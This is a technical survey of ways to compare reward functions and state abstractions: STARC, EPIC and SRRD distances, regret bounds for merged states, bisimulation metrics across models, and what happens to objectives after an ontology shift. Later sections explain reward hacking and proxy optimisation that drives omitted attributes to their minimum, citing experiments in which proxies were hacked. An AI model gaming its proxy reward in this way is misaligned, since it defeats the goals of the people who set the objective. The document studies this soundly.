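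*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) compares two reward functions by first replacing each with a standard version, the shortest function that differs from it only by shaping and redistribution. It then divides each standard version by its length and takes half the ordinary distance between the results, which gives a number between 0 and 1. The paper uses this distance to measure errors in reward functions inferred from behaviour, and finds that slightly wrong assumptions about how people choose can produce very large errors.

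Each policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are the expected discounted number of times it makes each transition. Its return is the sum of these coordinates, each multiplied by the reward for that transition, so a reward function gives a direction in which return increases. Standardising works because it removes the parts of a reward function that lie in directions along which no two policies differ. The standard STARC distance between two reward functions is sin(θ/2), where θ is the angle between their directions after standardising.

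### What the STARC bounds guarantee

Let W be the worst regret, measured by R₁, that an agent can incur by switching from one policy to another that R₂ rates at least as highly. Express W as a share of the range of returns under R₁. For any environment and any STARC distance d, Skalse and colleagues prove that there are positive constants L and U such that

L · d(R₁, R₂) ≤ W ≤ U · d(R₁, R₂)

for all pairs of reward functions. (If every policy is equally good under R₁, the range is zero and they treat the case separately.) The upper bound means that a small distance guarantees a small worst-case regret. The lower bound means that a large distance always reflects a real disagreement about some pair of policies.

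The two bounds also determine the distance up to constant factors. Suppose another distance d′ satisfies them with constants L′ and U′. Then L·d ≤ W ≤ U′·d′, so d ≤ (U′/L)·d′. Similarly, d′ ≤ (U/L′)·d.

EPIC distance cannot provide a lower bound on regret in every environment. Gleave and colleagues give the example of an environment that moves to a random state whatever the agent does. If rewards depend only on the states, all policies earn the same return and regret is always zero, so a distance that ignores the environment will be too large. A STARC distance is zero in this case because its standard form depends on the transition function τ.

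The constants still allow a wide range of losses, though, so the distance can't be read as the share of value at risk. Suppose Armstrong's agent, which must decide whether its reward was for red objects or for cubes, can repeatedly make a red cube, a blue egg or a blue cube. "Red" gives these rewards of 1, 0 and 0, and "cube" gives them 1, 0 and 1. With only one state, standardising just subtracts the average, and the standard STARC distance is 0.5. But W is 1, the maximum, because "cube" gives a blue cube the same reward as a red one, and an agent that switches from red cubes to blue ones loses all its reward under "red".

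Now suppose the agent learns to distinguish ten kinds of blue egg, all worthless under both reward functions. W is still 1, but the distance falls to 0.40, because the functions now agree on eleven of twelve options instead of two of three. This is consistent with the theorem, since L and U can differ between environments. A fall in the distance after a refinement is therefore not evidence that two objectives have moved closer together.

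### How well the distances predict regret

Skalse and colleagues compared 223 measures on 49,152 pairs of reward functions. They generated random environments with 32 states, 4 actions and a discount factor of 0.95. In each environment, they started from pairs of random reward functions and moved from one to the other in 16 steps, so that the sample included both close and distant pairs. They computed the correlation between each measure and the regret from following one function's best policy under the other. They averaged this regret over both directions and scaled it by the range of returns.

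| Standard form | Normalised? | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0.304 |
| EPIC | No | 0.122 |
| EPIC | Yes | 0.778 |
| DARD | Yes | 0.782 |
| VAL (STARC) | Yes | 0.856 |

All the rows use ordinary length and plain distance. Normalising matters more than choosing among EPIC, DARD and VAL. Standardising without normalising did worse than doing neither.

The choice of norm, the formula for length and distance, had a large effect too. VAL's correlation rose to 0.873 with a norm that sums absolute values instead of squares, and fell to about 0.71 with other choices. These versions are all STARC distances and equivalent up to constant factors, so the factors matter in practice. EPIC was more sensitive to the norm, and one combination of norms reduced its correlation to 0.052. The best single measure, at 0.876, was not a STARC distance. It removed shaping but not redistribution,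 and it weighted each transition by its probability, which may have had a similar effect.

These results are for small environments, where the researchers could compute everything. They also tested Reacher, a continuous environment in which a simulated arm moves towards a target. Its states have eleven dimensions and its actions have two, so they had to estimate the STARC distance from samples. The version of STARC they used ranges from 0 to 2.

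| Function compared with the true reward | Estimated distance |
|---|---|
| The same reward with random shaping | 0.90 |
| A reward that adds a second, less important target | 1.26 |
| A random reward | 1.38 |
| The negative of the true reward | 1.71 |

The order is what we would expect, but the first distance should be 0 and the last should be 2. Skalse and colleagues think the first is too high because the estimate adds up absolute values, which turns all noise into extra distance. They don't consider this a serious problem for ranking reward functions, but it is a problem for deciding whether an objective has changed at all, because an estimate of 0.9 is compatible with no change. Anyone using the distance this way should first estimate it between the objective and a shaped copy of itself, and treat that result as the zero point.

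### When most transitions are missing

In a grid of 100 cells, an agent that can move only to neighbouring cells makes fewer than 400 different transitions, while EPIC's formula covers at least 10,000. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) measures the effect of missing transitions in an environment with eight states. The researchers applied random shaping to a constant reward 1,000 times and each time used the usual sampling version of EPIC to standardise the reward for one transition. The result should always be the same, and with every transition available its standard deviation was 0. With about 33% missing it was 2.84, and with about 77% missing it was 7.36. The sampling formula divides by the number of transitions there would be if none were missing, so when many are missing the averages are too small to cancel the shaping.

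The *Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance* (SRRD) takes most of its averages over transitions that can follow one another in the data. Doing this in EPIC's formula leaves some of the potentials uncancelled, because the states that follow s are no longer distributed like those that follow s′. SRRD therefore adds four more averages to cancel the leftover potentials. The last step is again to compute the Pearson distance.

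Nyanhongo and colleagues prove upper bounds on how much shaping remains in the standard form when transitions are missing. They measure this error relative to the largest value the standard form could take. If M is the largest potential and Z the largest reward, the relative error is at most M/Z for EPIC, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/(3Z) for SRRD. The largest possible value grows with the number of terms, and SRRD has twice as many terms as DARD, so part of its advantage comes from how they define the error.

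Their experiments are stronger evidence. On grids of 20 × 20 cells, they compared samples from two equivalent reward functions, whose true distance is zero. When the agent could move only to adjacent cells, the samples covered less than 10% of all transitions. In that setting, EPIC did almost as badly as a comparison without standardising, and SRRD came much closer to zero. In another test, a program had to identify which agent had produced a reward function by finding the most similar ones it had seen. This test covered seven domains, including a combat game and hospital records, with four kinds of reward function in each. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of the 28 cases and than DARD in 24. Its accuracy ranged from 1 percentage point below EPIC's to about 15 points above.

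Nyanhongo and colleagues left STARC out of these tests. They object that it needs the value function V, and that estimating V can take as much computation as training a policy, which comparing reward functions directly was meant to avoid.

### Comparing a pullback with a new objective

To apply these distances after a change of ontology, we need reward functions on the new model. If the actions are the same in both models, a translation map φ turns an old reward function R into

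R_φ(t, a, t′) = Σ φ(s | t) φ(s′ | t′) R(s, a, s′),

where t and t′ are new states and the sum runs over all pairs of old states. Given another objective on the new model, such as one the agent has learned, we can compute its distance from R_φ.

Whether two reward functions count as different depends on φ, the map between the old and new states. In the coin-under-the-cup example, de Blanc's method gave no basis for choosing between a map that matches heads with new state 1 and one that matches heads with new state 2. Suppose the agent's new objective is to be in state 1. Under the first map, the pullback of the old objective is identical to the new objective, so the STARC distance is 0. Under the second, the pullback is a constant minus the new objective, so the distance is 1.

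STARC also needs transition probabilities, which usually differ between the old and new models. Skalse and colleagues recommend using those of the environment where the agent will use the reward function. After an ontology shift, the natural choice is the new model's probabilities, because the agent plans with that model and both objectives are functions of its states. We can then use the distance to judge whether the two objectives rank policies alike if the new model is correct.

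But this choice creates a problem for the pullback. Suppose the new model of the agent that bets on a coin has the same states as the old one but gives heads a probability of 49%. When the designer thought the coin was fair, R₁ and R₂ were two ways to write the same objective. Translation leaves both functions unchanged because the states are the same. But in the new model a bet is worth 1 under R₁ and 0.49 × 201 − 0.51 × 199 = −3 under R₂, so the agent should always bet under R₁ and never under R₂. The STARC distance between the two functions has gone from 0 to 1, and the agent's behavior depends on which one the designer happened to write down.

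Skalse and Abate prove that for any two different transition functions, however similar, some pair of reward functions is equivalent under the first and at the maximum distance under the second. The example needs large stakes because the change in probabilities is small. If R₂ had paid 3 on heads and −1 on tails, a bet would still be worth 0.96 in the new model and the agent would keep betting. The theorem rules out a general guarantee that equivalent reward functions stay close after a small change, but it doesn't show that ordinary objectives are this sensitive.

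They prove a similar result for the discount factor, which holds unless actions have no effect on the next state. If a designer shapes a reward function with a potential Φ for discount factor γ₁ but the agent uses γ₂, the shaping leaves an extra reward of (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′), which can outweigh the original objective if the potential is large enough. Switching to a model with time steps of a different length would normally change γ.

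EPIC avoids the choice between old and new transition probabilities. Reward functions that it treats as equivalent in the old model also stay equivalent after translation under any map, as long as γ stays the same. If two old reward functions differ only by scaling and shaping, so do their pullbacks, because the pullback of a shaping term is another shaping term, whose potential at t is the average of Φ over the old states that φ assigns to t. EPIC always counts the two betting functions as different, which looks like a mistake if the coin is fair but a sensible precaution if the designer may be wrong about its fairness.

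The drawbacks are the weaker regret bound and the influence of transitions that are impossible under the new model. Wulfe and colleagues' objection to such transitions is weaker for a pullback, whose values come from a formula, than for an objective the agent has learned from experience. The user must also choose a distribution over the new states, and nothing in the old objective indicates how to weight them.

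## How much of an objective is lost when states are merged or features dropped?

Suppose an agent's old model has four equally likely outcomes, and its new model merges the first with the second and the third with the fourth. Each merged outcome gets the average utility of its two members. The table shows the effect on three goals. Worst regret is the most the agent can lose by switching to an option that scores at least as high under the merged utilities.

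| Goal | Utilities before | Utilities after | Correlation | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0.5, 0.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 0.894 | 1 out of 3 |
| Alternating | 0, 3, 0, 3 | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | undefined | 3 out of 3 |
| Threshold | 0, 0, 3, 3 | 0, 0, 3, 3 | 1 | 0 out of 3 |

The merger keeps 1 of 2 bits in every row, but it preserves the threshold goal fully and loses the alternating goal completely. Counting bits therefore does not measure lost value.

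A more informative measure is the share of a goal's variance that lies between the merged groups rather than inside them. This share is 80% for the graded goal, zero for the alternating goal and 100% for the threshold goal. It equals the square of the correlation, where the correlation is defined. The graded goal's correlation is therefore 0.894, but the agent can still lose a third of the goal's range, because it no longer has a reason to prefer the fourth outcome to the third.

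### Merging states that are nearly alike

When an agent makes a series of decisions, merging states can also hide where its actions lead. Let Q*(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. A merger is an *exact abstraction* if, for each action, all the states in a merged group have the same Q*. The best action in one state is then the best in every state of its group, so the agent loses nothing.

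Few environments contain states that match exactly. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2016), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, therefore allow the values of Q* in a group to differ by up to ε. They prove that if an agent finds the best policy for the coarse model and follows it in the detailed one, its regret from any starting state is at most

2ε / (1 − γ)².

The proof first bounds the error in the coarse model's estimate of Q* by ε/(1 − γ). The agent may overrate one action by that much and underrate another by the same amount, so each choice loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) in value. Summing these losses over a discounted run gives the other factor of 1/(1 − γ).

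With rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can earn more than 1/(1 − γ). For ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 2 out of a possible 10. For the same ε and γ = 0.99, the bound is 200, which exceeds the maximum of 100 and so rules nothing out. The bound is informative only when ε is below (1 − γ)/2, so an agent that looks further ahead needs closer matches.

An agent usually has to solve the detailed problem to find Q*, which defeats much of the purpose of simplifying it. Abel and colleagues also give a bound for merging states whose rewards and transition probabilities differ by at most ε. That bound is much weaker:

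2ε(1 + γ(n − 1)) / (1 − γ)³,

where n is the number of detailed states. With 100 states, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, it is about 1,800 out of a possible 10.

Later work refines these results. *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space* (2025) measures a separate worst-case gap in Q* for each merged state, which shows where a coarse model loses value. *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions* (2026) proves that, for a fixed number of steps, the upper and lower bounds computed on a coarse model converge to the true value as the partition becomes finer. This helps a modeller who can keep splitting states, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular coarse model is accurate.

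### When a good coarse policy is hard to learn

A bound on the best coarse policy doesn't guarantee that an agent will find that policy. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with three states in a row, where the agent can move left, move right or stay. Staying in the last state earns a reward of 1, and staying in either of the others earns 0.001. The first two states have similar Q* values, so the abstraction merges them.

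A planner that weights the two merged states equally calculates that moving right has an even chance of reaching the last state, so it goes right, which is the best policy. But a learner that starts in the first state and repeatedly tries left, right and stay in that order never reaches the last state, because it goes back left from the second state before trying right again. Since it sees a single merged state, it concludes that no action leads out and settles for 0.001 per step. Merging the states has destroyed the Markov property, so what the learner observes depends on its own behaviour.

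The thesis also tested mergers meant to work for many goals. In one grid of four rooms, the goal could be in any of three corners, and each cell had a colour that affected neither rewards nor movement. Mergers based on a sample of tasks helped a standard learning algorithm earn more reward over 100 attempts. In a larger grid without colours, the same procedure reduced about 200 states to about 150 and hardly affected learning, but treating each room as a single state ruined it.

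Dropping a feature is therefore harmless if no goal the agent may receive depends on it, either directly or through its effect on what happens next. Testing a sample of goals can't fully establish this. The thesis merges two states if doing so is safe in at least a fraction 1 − δ of tasks, and its guarantee allows the remaining tasks to contribute an expected loss of 3δ times the maximum value, or 30% of that value when δ = 0.1.

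### The bisimulation metric

*Bisimulation* is a stricter standard that doesn't require knowing Q*. Two states are bisimilar if every action gives the same immediate reward in both and the same probability of reaching each class of bisimilar states. The definition is recursive, but an algorithm can apply it by starting with all states in one class and splitting any class that violates the definition until none does.

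Any difference in probability, however small, breaks the equivalence. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012; first presented in 2004) replaced it with a distance. This required a way to compare distributions over next states that takes into account how different those states are.

The *Wasserstein distance* does this. Imagine probability as earth piled on the states, and let d(s, s′) be the cost of moving one unit from s to s′. The distance between two distributions P and Q is the cost of the cheapest plan that turns one pile into the other:

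W_d(P, Q) = min Σ m(s, s′) d(s, s′),

where m(s, s′) is the amount moved from s to s′. The amounts leaving each state must add up to its probability under P, and the amounts arriving must add up to its probability under Q. In a corridor where d counts cells, a distribution concentrated on cell 1 is at distance 1 from one concentrated on cell 2, and at distance 4 from one concentrated on cell 5. KL divergence is infinite in both cases. *Methods for computing state similarity in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) lists seven other names for what it calls the Kantorovich metric, including "Earth Mover's Distance".

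The *bisimulation metric* combines this distance with the difference in rewards:

d(s, s′) = maxₐ [ (1 − γ)|R(s, a) − R(s′, a)| + γ W_d(τ(· | s, a), τ(· | s′, a)) ].

Rewards and distances both lie between 0 and 1. Ferns and colleagues suggest these weights but allow others. Because the formula uses d itself to measure how far probability moves, the computation starts with d = 0 everywhere and applies the formula repeatedly. At γ = 0.9, every distance is within 0.01 of its final value after 44 rounds. The distance is zero exactly when two states are bisimilar, and it changes smoothly with the rewards and probabilities.

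Suppose state v gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, and state u gives 0 forever. States s and t give no reward themselves. State s leads to v with probability 0.50 and otherwise to u, while t leads to v with probability 0.51. The distance between u and v is 1, so the distance between the two next-state distributions is 0.01, and d(s, t) = 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009. Exact bisimulation treats s and t as simply different.

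Ferns and colleagues prove that the optimal values of two states differ by at most d(s, s′)/(1 − γ). In the example, this bound is 0.09, exactly the difference between the values of s (4.5) and t (4.59). They also show that if every state in a merged group is within ε of a chosen member, the group's value in the coarse model is within 2ε/(1 − γ)² of each member's true value. Abel and colleagues' bound has the same form but limits regret rather than errors in estimated value.

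The four-outcome case has only one decision, so γ = 0 and the metric is the difference in utility. With utilities scaled from 0 to 1, the merged outcomes differ by 1/3 under the graded goal and by 1 under the alternating goal, which matches the regrets. A generalised version of the metric compares states in different decision processes.

The metric takes a lot of computation. On a 5 × 5 grid, Ferns and colleagues tried replacing the Wasserstein distance with one that ignores how similar the classes of states are. This version was 100 to 10,000 times faster, but at high γ it jumped from merging no states to merging all of them as ε grew.

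If the agent doesn't know the transition probabilities, it must estimate the distances from experience. *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (2021) explains that this would require many samples of what follows each action in each state, which an agent moving through the environment can't collect at will. The paper instead derives an upper bound on the Wasserstein term that the agent can estimate from ordinary experience, and uses it to bound the difference in value between the two models.

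### How few distinctions can a model keep?

*Rate-distortion theory*, which Claude Shannon founded, describes how much information a code must retain to keep its errors below a chosen level. The *rate* is the mutual information I(S; S̄) = H(S) − H(S | S̄), the number of bits that the compressed description S̄ provides about the original S. The *distortion* is the average severity of the errors.

The best way to merge states within a one-bit limit depends on how the user defines the loss from merging. In the four-outcome model, merging the first outcome with the third and the second with the fourth keeps one bit, and the alternating goal loses nothing. Merging the first three outcomes and leaving the fourth alone keeps only 0.81 bits, but an agent with the graded goal can still make the best choice. If the fourth outcome becomes unavailable, though, that agent can't tell an outcome worth 2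 from one worth 0.

Abel, Arumugam and colleagues (2019), in *State Abstraction as Compression in Apprenticeship Learning*, applied the theory to an agent that learns from an expert. Their algorithm searches for a merger φ that minimises

H(S̄) + β E[ D(π_E(· | s) ‖ π(· | φ(s))) ],

where π_E is the expert's policy, π is a policy on the merged states and β sets the price of imitating the expert badly. If the average divergence is at most k, the agent's average loss of value is at most √(2k) times the maximum value. This says nothing once k reaches one half.

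*A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* reports a test of the algorithm on a grid of four rooms with a reward of 1 in the far corner. With a single merged state, the best policies the algorithm found lost about 0.45 in expected value compared with the expert. With two, an agent could do almost as well as the expert. At β = 1, the algorithm produced four states that roughly corresponded to the direction the expert would move.

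Those four states record what the expert does and little else about the rooms, so they would be of little use to an agent whose goal was in another corner. The distortion measures departures from one policy, so the method keeps the distinctions that matter for one goal in one environment and can discard any others. The method also requires an expert who already knows how to achieve the goal.

*Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (Rosas, 2026) replaces the expert with a distance based on rewards and transitions. The method compresses actions as well as states, because two states can be alike except that "left" in one does what "right" does in the other. The bisimulation metric compares actions by name, so it treats such states as different. Rosas instead matches each action with the most similar action in the other state.

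The main theorem separates two sources of error. Let V* be the true optimal values and V̂ the values an agent obtains by planning in the coarse model and translating back. Then

max |V̂ − V*| ≤ (learning error + abstraction error) / (1 − γ).

The *learning error* is the largest change that another round of planning would make to the coarse values, so it shrinks as the agent plans. The *abstraction error* is the largest expected distance, over all states, between a state and the one obtained by mapping it to the coarse model and back. It measures the loss from this mapping in units of reward, which a count of lost bits doesn't do.

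If the abstraction error is 0.05 and γ = 0.9, more planning cannot bring the bound below 0.5. Rosas therefore proposes that an agent start with a coarse model and refine it once the learning error has fallen to about the size of the abstraction error. The table compares the size of the first adaptive model that performed optimally under this rule with those of two exact abstractions. Sizes are percentages of the original number of state–action pairs, and Rosas calculates the adaptive model's size from the number of bits it keeps.

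| Task | Original pairs | Exact, actions compared by name | Exact, actions matched | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Rooms (navigation) | 1,664 | 100% | 95.2% | 31.8% |
| Taxi (collecting and delivering a passenger) | 3,006 | 100% | 33.3% | 15.9% |
| DoorKey (finding a key to reach a goal) | 1,165 | 100% | 20.1% | 13.3% |

Exact bisimulation did not make the model smaller on any of the tasks. The adaptive models could be smaller because they only had to support an optimal policy, while the exact models had to preserve every value. Most of the reduction came from merging states in Four Rooms and from merging actions in Taxi.

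Rosas also tested networks of up to seven computers, where each computer is more likely to fail if its neighbours have failed. As the networks grew, the models that achieved at least 99% of the best return kept a smaller share of the original information. They mostly kept information about local patterns of failure and the number of failed computers.

These are small problems with known dynamics. The algorithm also minimises average distortion, while the theorem uses the worst case, so a rarely visited state can have a large loss that barely affects the average. The theorem limits errors in value, but an agent that acts on wrong values can lose more than the size of the error, because it may repeat a bad choice at every step.

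### Leaving features out of the objective

An objective can also omit a feature that still matters to the person who wrote it. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) asked when this does unlimited harm. In their model, the world has L attributes and a person's utility increases with each of them. A robot maximises a *proxy*, a substitute objective that increases with J of the attributes and doesn't depend on the rest. Every attribute uses up a shared resource, so they can't all be unlimited.

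Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being, but the proxy includes only revenue and engagement. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero, and the system starts with 3 each for revenue and engagement and 6.4 each for diversity and well-being, a total of 18.8. As the system shifts resources towards the proxy, the total first rises to 20, when all four attributes equal 5, so someone who checked only the early results would think the proxy was working. The total then falls to 14.1, when revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and the other two are zero.

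Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends at its minimum. If one were any higher, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resource to increase an attribute the proxy includes.

The harm is limited in the example because diversity and well-being can't fall below zero. It could be unlimited if utility were x + y and the constraint were eˣ + eʸ ≤ 2. The best state is then x = y = 0. A robot that maximises only x will push x towards 0.693, its upper limit under the constraint, and each further increase in x requires a larger decrease in y. Once y has fallen to −10, reducing it further can raise x by less than 0.0001, but the robot will keep doing so because it maximises only x.

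The general theorem is that, for any level of utility u, however low, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually brings utility below u if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds exactly when, for every u, the set of possible states with utility of at least u is closed and bounded. Loosely, any large enough change to the world must either be impossible or bring utility below u. Diminishing returns tend to produce this situation, because each extra unit of an attribute in the proxy adds less utility for the resources it uses.

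Much of the argument depends on the assumption that every attribute uses a shared resource. A robot gains nothing by changing an attribute that doesn't compete with its proxy, such as the colour of the cells in the grid. The theorem also assumes that the robot pursues the proxy to its limit. A proxy can do some harm without either assumption, but both matter for the claim that the harm is unbounded.

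Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two remedies for omitting attributes from the proxy. The first is for the robot to hold all the omitted attributes constant, so that every gain in a suitably chosen proxy is also a gain in the person's utility. The second is for the person to keep replacing the proxy with one that lists the attributes that currently matter most relative to their resource cost. This guarantees improvement for a while if the robot moves slowly and doesn't waste resources. Combining the two leads to the best possible state if utility and the constraint have suitable shapes.

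Holding an attribute constant is harder after a change of representation. A robot can keep well-being steady even if its proxy objective ignores it, but only while its model has a variable for well-being. Merging all levels of well-being in a new model removes that variable.

### Why ignoring fine distinctions is rarely safe

A designer might hope that a simplified objective would at least never reverse a preference. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions *hackable* if some pair of policies π and π′ satisfies

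J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Two reward functions are *unhackable* if improving a policy by one function can never make it worse by the other. This is a weaker requirement than ordering all policies the same way, because one function can rank two policies equally while the other ranks one of them higher.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each clean room is worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because it never ranks a worse set of rooms above a better one. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen. If the rooms are instead worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each is also unhackable. But if the kitchen is worth 3, that proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic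 and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above cleaning the kitchen alone.

These safe cases depend on the robot having a short list of definite options. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent can choose any policy, including random ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them rates all policies equally. Each reward function sets a direction in which return increases, and unless the two directions coincide, some change of policy raises one return and lowers the other. Random policies let the agent make that change. The result still holds if the agent is limited to policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or to policies that are nearly deterministic.

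A merger can reverse an agent's choices that involve risk without reversing the order of any definite outcomes. With the graded goal, the merged utilities create ties among the four definite outcomes but no reversals. Suppose the agent can choose between the second outcome and a lottery that gives the third outcome with probability 0.1 and the first with probability 0.9. Under the original goal, the second outcome has a utility of 1 and the lottery has an expected utility of 0.2. After the merger, these values are 0.5 and 0.7, so the agent takes the lottery.

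If the agent has only finitely many policies, there is always an unhackable proxy that is not equivalent to the original objective and does not assign all policies the same value. But a designer may not be able to find a proxy that only ignores certain distinctions and adds none. In one environment with two states and two actions, for example, any reward function that ties three of the four deterministic policies also ties the fourth.

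Skalse and colleagues infer that a reward function for a narrow task will always be hackable with respect to a person's broader values. They call their definition "arguably too strict", because it doesn't distinguish tiny reversals from catastrophic ones and it counts policies that an agent would be very unlikely to find. They suggest ignoring reversals that lower utility by less than some tolerance. Under the graded goal, no reversal can lower utility by more than 1, because the merger changes each utility by only 0.5. Hackability doesn't mean that hacking will occur. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising hand-made proxies led to hacking in five of nine settings.

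Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a less strict definition of hackability in 2024, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses. The definition covers only proxies that are correlated with the true reward over the behaviour of a *reference policy*, such as the agent's policy before training. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy.

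By this definition, whether merged utilities are hackable depends on what the agent was doing before. A reference policy that chooses among the four outcomes at random is worth 1.5 under the graded goal. An agent that optimises the merged utilities chooses the third or fourth outcome, worth at least 2, so the utilities are not hackable. If the reference policy instead chooses the fourth outcome nine times in ten and the first otherwise, it is worth 2.7. The merged utilities are then perfectly correlated with the goal over the outcomes the policy reaches, but an agent that optimises them may choose the third outcome and do worse than before.

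## Can objectives over different state spaces be compared by optimal transport?

A modeller who merges states knows which detailed states each coarse state contains. An agent that replaces its whole model may have no such list, and its old and new objectives then have no states in common. *Optimal transport*, the branch of mathematics behind the Wasserstein distance, offers two ways to compare them. One extends the bisimulation metric to states in different models. The other uses only the distances between states within each model and matches the two patterns of distances.

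In their survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026) note that the cost of moving probability determines what an algorithm treats as similar. The result of a comparison therefore depends heavily on where that cost comes from.

### A bisimulation metric between two models

Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, take the cost from rewards and their consequences. Let two decision processes have the same actions and discount factor. The distance between a state s of the first and a state s′ of the second is

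d(s, s′) = maxₐ [ |R₁(s, a) − R₂(s′, a)| + γ W_d(τ₁(· | s, a), τ₂(· | s′, a)) ].

W_d is the Wasserstein distance, which weights the probability moved from a state of one model to a state of the other by d itself. Unlike Ferns and colleagues' version, the formula doesn't multiply the reward gap by 1 − γ, so distances are in units of total discounted reward.

As with the single-process metric, we compute the distances by setting them to zero and applying the formula repeatedly. The first round gives the gap in immediate reward, and each later round includes rewards one step further ahead. The previous round's distances enter the formula only through the term multiplied by γ, so each round multiplies the error by at most γ. After n rounds, the error is at most γⁿR̄/(1 − γ), where R̄ is the largest reward gap between the models for any action.

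Suppose the old model has an absorbing state s, one that the agent can never leave, with a reward of 1 at every step. The new model splits it into two absorbing states, t₁ with a reward of 1 and t₂ with a reward of 0.8. At γ = 0.9, the formula gives d(s, t₁) = 0 + 0.9d(s, t₁), so d(s, t₁) is 0. It also gives d(s, t₂) = 0.2 + 0.9d(s, t₂), so d(s, t₂) is 2. The computation approaches 2 gradually, giving 0.2, 0.38 and 0.542 in the first three rounds.

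These distances limit how much the best achievable return can differ between the two states:

|V₁*(s) − V₂*(s′)| ≤ d(s, s′),

where V* is the optimal value of a state. In the example, s and t₁ are worth 10 and t₂ is worth 8, so the bound is exact.

The metric also obeys a triangle inequality across models. For any state s″ of a third model, the distance from s to s′ is at most the distance from s to s″ plus the distance from s″ to s′. The proof combines a transport plan from the first model to the third with one from the third to the second. If an agent changes its model twice, the sum of the two distances is therefore an upper bound on the total, which de Blanc's fitted score doesn't provide.

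### What happens to an old policy

An agent might keep its old policy π after changing its model. In a new state s′, it would use a translation map f to find an old state f(s′) and do what π prescribes there. Tao and colleagues prove that its regret in any new state is at most

2/(1 − γ) · max d(f(s′), s′) + (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) · max [V₁*(s) − V₁^π(s)].

The first maximum runs over the new states and the second over the old ones. The second term comes from mistakes the policy already made in the old model, and it is zero if π was optimal there.

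The example can be extended with a starting state that has no reward and two actions, left and right. In the old model both lead to s, so an optimal policy may choose either. In the new model left leads to t₁ and right leads to t₂. An agent whose old policy chose right gets 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 when it could have had 9, a regret of 1.8. The bound is 20 × 2 = 40, although no policy in this example has a return above 10. For the bound to fall below 10, the two rewards would have to differ by less than 0.05.

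The distance between the old and new starting states is also 1.8, even though both have an optimal value of 9. The metric takes the maximum over all actions, so it reflects the loss from going right as well as the value of going left. This makes it more informative than comparing optimal values, which would show no change.

Tao and colleagues tested their bounds on randomly generated processes with 20 states and five actions, running 100 trials at each of nine discount factors. Their regret bound, which they had proved, held in every trial, while a measure that Song and colleagues proposed in 2016 did not bound the regret. In other tests, they simplified the processes by replacing half the states with representatives, or added noise to the transition probabilities. Their bounds on the resulting errors were much tighter than those from the single-process metric. For the error in value caused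 by replacing states, the new bound is at most half the old one.

Estimating the distances from experience takes many samples. Suppose reward gaps are at most 1 and γ = 0.9, so that distances range from 0 to 10, and a user wants to estimate them to within 1 with 95% confidence. For 20 states, Tao and colleagues' formula gives a sufficient sample size of about 6 million for each action in each state. Fewer may be enough, but the formula's sample size grows with the square of the number of states and the fourth power of 1/(1 − γ).

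### Why a large distance may leave the goal unchanged

The metric compares two complete decision processes, so it needs both reward functions as inputs. In the example, the reward of 0.8 was supplied from outside. If the agent had used the pullback, t₁ and t₂ would both have inherited a reward of 1, and both distances would have been zero. The metric doesn't determine which of these reward functions is the right translation.

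The distance also responds to changes of belief. Suppose an agent thinks that pulling a lever leads to an absorbing state with a reward of 1 per step, and then learns that half the time it leads instead to one with a reward of 0. The agent still wants the same thing, but at γ = 0.9 the distance between the old and new starting states is 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 = 4.5.

The metric also depends on the scale of the rewards, which is a more serious defect for measuring goals. Doubling every reward doesn't change the agent's choices, but an absorbing state with a reward of 1 is at distance 10 from the same state with a reward of 2. That is five times the distance between s and t₂, where the rewards do give the agent a reason to choose differently. Potential shaping also changes the distance, and like Euclidean distance, the metric can put opposite objectives close together if their rewards are small.

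None of this matters for the use Tao and colleagues propose, which is comparing a simulator with the real environment before transferring a policy. Both reward functions are then in the same units, and a bound on lost value should be in those units too. But after an ontology shift, a newly learned reward function may not use the old scale.

Tao and colleagues relax the assumption of shared actions by defining a "lax" version that compares each action in one state with the closest action in the other, whatever their names. The bound on optimal values still holds, and the regret bound holds if the agent also translates each action to its closest match.

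### The cost of an exact answer

Pérez (2026), in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, shows that computing the bisimulation metric amounts to solving a game. Each position is a pair of states. One player picks the action that makes the two states look most different, and an opponent picks the transport plan that makes them look most alike. The value of the game is the bisimulation distance between the states. The result also applies to states from two different models, because a modeller can combine both sets of states into a single process.

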